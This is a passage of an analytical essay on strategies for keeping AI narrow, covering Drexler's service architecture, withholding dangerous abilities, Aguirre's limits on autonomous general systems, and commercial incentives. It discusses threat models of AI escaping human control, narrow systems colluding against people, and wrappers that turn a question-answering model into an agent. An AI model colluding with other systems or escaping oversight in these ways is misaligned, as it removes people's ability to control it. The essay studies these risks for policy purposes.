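The more basic limitation is that the general system has to exist first. Distillation protects the public from the products a company releases, but the company still holds the original system, which somebody could steal or misuse. Drexler presents the scheme as a way to reduce risk while researchers look for a fuller solution. Companies now have strong general models, so they could try it today, but it can no longer prevent anybody from building such models.

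### Many specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a different arrangement called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general intelligence would come from a large collection of services such as translation, engineering design and planning. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover nearly every task without any single agent pursuing goals across all of them. Drexler argues that broad abilities "are best built by composing well-focused competencies" and that unified agents would add no compelling benefit.

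The parts can have broad knowledge. A translator needs to know a lot about the world to translate well, but Drexler argues that it can have this knowledge and still do nothing except translate. The arrangement could therefore work even if all of a language model's abilities improved together, because it limits the job each part does.

Narrow parts can have a broad range of abilities once people connect them, because reduction applies to the assembled system. Suppose a company runs one service that searches scientific papers, one that plans chemical reactions, one that orders supplies, and one that divides a request into steps for the others. None of them could make a dangerous compound alone. But if making the compound reduces to searching, planning and ordering, the four together may be able to do most of it.

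Testing each service separately would miss this. With 20 services, there are 20 single-service tests, but 8,000 possible sequences of three calls and 3.2 million sequences of five. Most sequences would achieve nothing, but an evaluator can't tell in advance which ones matter. Because mistakes compound along a sequence, an assembled system may also become good at a dangerous task quite abruptly.

Drexler saw this problem in 2015, warning of "the possibility of composing safe components to build risky systems". The earlier paper also treats dividing a task into smaller ones as a separate speciality. That makes the dividing service the most important one to guard, because it supplies the translation that a reduction needs. One advantage of a collection of services is that people can record or block each request as it passes from one service to another, whereas a single model can take all the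 steps internally.

In the 2019 report, Drexler warns that the services could help people build dangerous agents, give malicious people new powers, and make some products addictive. He also says that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in the collection of services. Drexler disagrees with Bengio's team about how likely narrow systems are to work together against people. He thinks such collusion would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

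Competitive programming counts against the claim that composition is the best way to build broad ability. o1-ioi used a hand-built, composed system in which one part wrote programs, another tested them and a third chose which to submit. Choosing submissions this way instead of at random added 57 points to its score at the 2024 Olympiad. o3 later did much of the checking itself and scored far higher, but it also had extra training, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from doing its own checking.

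OpenAI's protein experiment gives composition more support, because a general model proposed shapes while specialised models supplied sequences and screened the results. But the general model worked out how to approach each target. Developers who connect specialised models to a general coordinator get the convenience of Drexler's services without the safety, because the broadest part of the system directs the other parts.

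### General models with some abilities withheld

Developers can also keep a model general and leave out only the few abilities that could do the most harm. Customers would give up very little, since most have no use for advice on weapons. The strategy would fail if the rest of the training supplied the missing ability, or if removing it also made the model much worse at useful related tasks. In the filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues kept a small model weak in hazardous biology, but Moonshot's model retained most of its improvement at hacking.

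Tu's test compares much stronger models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are close together on Epoch AI's general index, but the gap between real and shuffled proteins was 45 points for Claude and about one point for Astra. Astra did not learn the patterns in protein sequences despite its general strength. The companies' methods differ in many other ways, and OpenAI may never have decided to leave such data out, but the result supports the view that a model will lack an ability based on particular data if it isn't trained on that data.

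However, OpenAI's models can design proteins. In a second laboratory experiment, the company's researchers redesigned the binding loops of antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound to the target. Starting from a working antibody makes this easier than designing a protein from scratch. Still, a developer who withheld protein sequences to prevent protein design would have blocked one way of doing it but not another. An evaluator who tested only the model's memory for sequences would have called the removal a success. The right test is whether the model can complete the final task with whatever tools a user could plausibly add.

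Those tools matter because a system can still have an ability that was withheld from one of its models. Biohub's protein models are open, so anybody can connect them to a general model that lacks their knowledge. A general model without a dangerous ability and a specialist model without any general ability could each pass a safety review but fail it when combined.

### Restricting a combination

The remaining strategy is meant to avoid the question of which abilities can be separated. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system may have any two of these. A self-driving car can be autonomous and highly competent if it can only drive, and a research assistant can be broad and highly competent if a person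 directs its work.

Aguirre proposes several ways to discourage companies from building systems with the full combination. Companies that built them would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Builders of more limited systems would get a safe harbour from this liability. Governments would also cap the computation that companies use to train and run AI, and would require stronger safety guarantees for more dangerous systems.

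This strategy can work even if abilities are very highly correlated. If nobody could make a model good at chemistry without making it equally good at virology, law and programming, a regulator could still forbid companies from letting that model act without supervision. The strategy would fail only if autonomy inevitably came with the other two properties, or if people could restore it so easily that the rule had no effect.

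A model's ability to work alone seems to come with general strength, since Ruan et al. and Song et al. could each predict scores on agent tasks from ordinary benchmarks. Its permission to work alone is separate and depends on which tools it can use and how often a person has to approve its actions.

Bengio and colleagues use a similar division. They argue that an AI needs goals, intelligence and the means to act before it can escape human control, so removing any one of these would prevent most such risks. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals. They acknowledge that somebody could write a program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do next and carries out the answers. This reduces acting to answering questions, and the translation takes very little work. To prevent it, they propose having the system refuse to give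 answers that seem too likely to cause harm, along with laws and treaties.

Aguirre's proposal therefore depends on controlling who can run powerful models and how. It would be hard to enforce for models anyone can download. Capping only training would also leave a gap, because Samadi and colleagues reached gold-medal standard by using more computation to run an existing model. This supports Aguirre's decision to cap the computation used for running models as well as for training them.

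Misuse is a bigger gap. A broad, highly competent system that obeys its user is still dangerous if the user wants to make a weapon, and supervision by that user doesn't reduce the danger. The triple combination also doesn't cover a program like MegaSyn, which has no generality. Aguirre's stricter rules for dangerous systems could cover both cases, but regulators would then need to know which abilities a model has and whether its developer can remove the most dangerous ones. Developers would still have to separate abilities, though fewer of them.

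### Commercial pressure

A strategy for keeping AI narrow can be technically sound and still fail because narrow systems earn less. Aguirre attributes the race towards general AI partly to companies that hope to automate labour in a world economy worth $100 trillion a year, and partly to governments that fear their rivals will get there first. A developer can sell one general model to every kind of customer, but has to recover the cost of a specialised model from a single field. Drexler expected competition to favour focused services, but the largest AI companies have put most of their effort into general models.

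The breakup of the AlphaFold team is only weak evidence that general AI is drawing people away from narrow work. Google DeepMind dissolved the team in July 2026, and DeepTech深科技's *AlphaFold团队散场背后，是蛋白质AI发展的停滞* (2026) reports that the company had moved most of AlphaFold's authors to other projects, including its general model, Gemini. But those projects also included specialised work on enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion, and some of the researchers joined Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. Moult's explanation is that DeepMind had finished what it set out to do.

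Commercial pressure is a different obstacle to narrow AI from technical inseparability. If customers prefer a model that is good at both chemistry and virology, developers who can separate the two may lose sales by offering a model that is excellent at one and poor at the other, but rules can change that incentive. No law could produce such a model if nobody could separate the two abilities.

Suppose a general system earns a company $100 million a year and a specialised one earns $60 million. Each year the general system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected cost of $100 million. If other people bear that cost, the company will build the general system. If the company has to pay for the damage, the general system earns nothing on average, so the company will build the specialised one, provided it is safe and exempt.

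This works only if the company can pay. With $1 billion in assets, it can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected cost is $10 million. The general system is then worth $90 million a year to its owner and remains the better investment. Liability is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry Aguirre most, unless the law also requires enough insurance to cover them. This is a good reason to add limits on computation, which take effect before any harm occurs. Aguirre argues that governments could enforce these limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Governments would still need to agree with one another, since each may fear that its rivals will ignore the limits.

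How strict the rules have to be also depends on why abilities go together. If developers have to pay for each ability separately, as in Epoch AI's contingent world, leaving some out saves money, and modest penalties might be enough to persuade them to do it. If the same training improves everything, a narrow model takes extra work to build and then earns less, so only much stronger rules would make it worth building.
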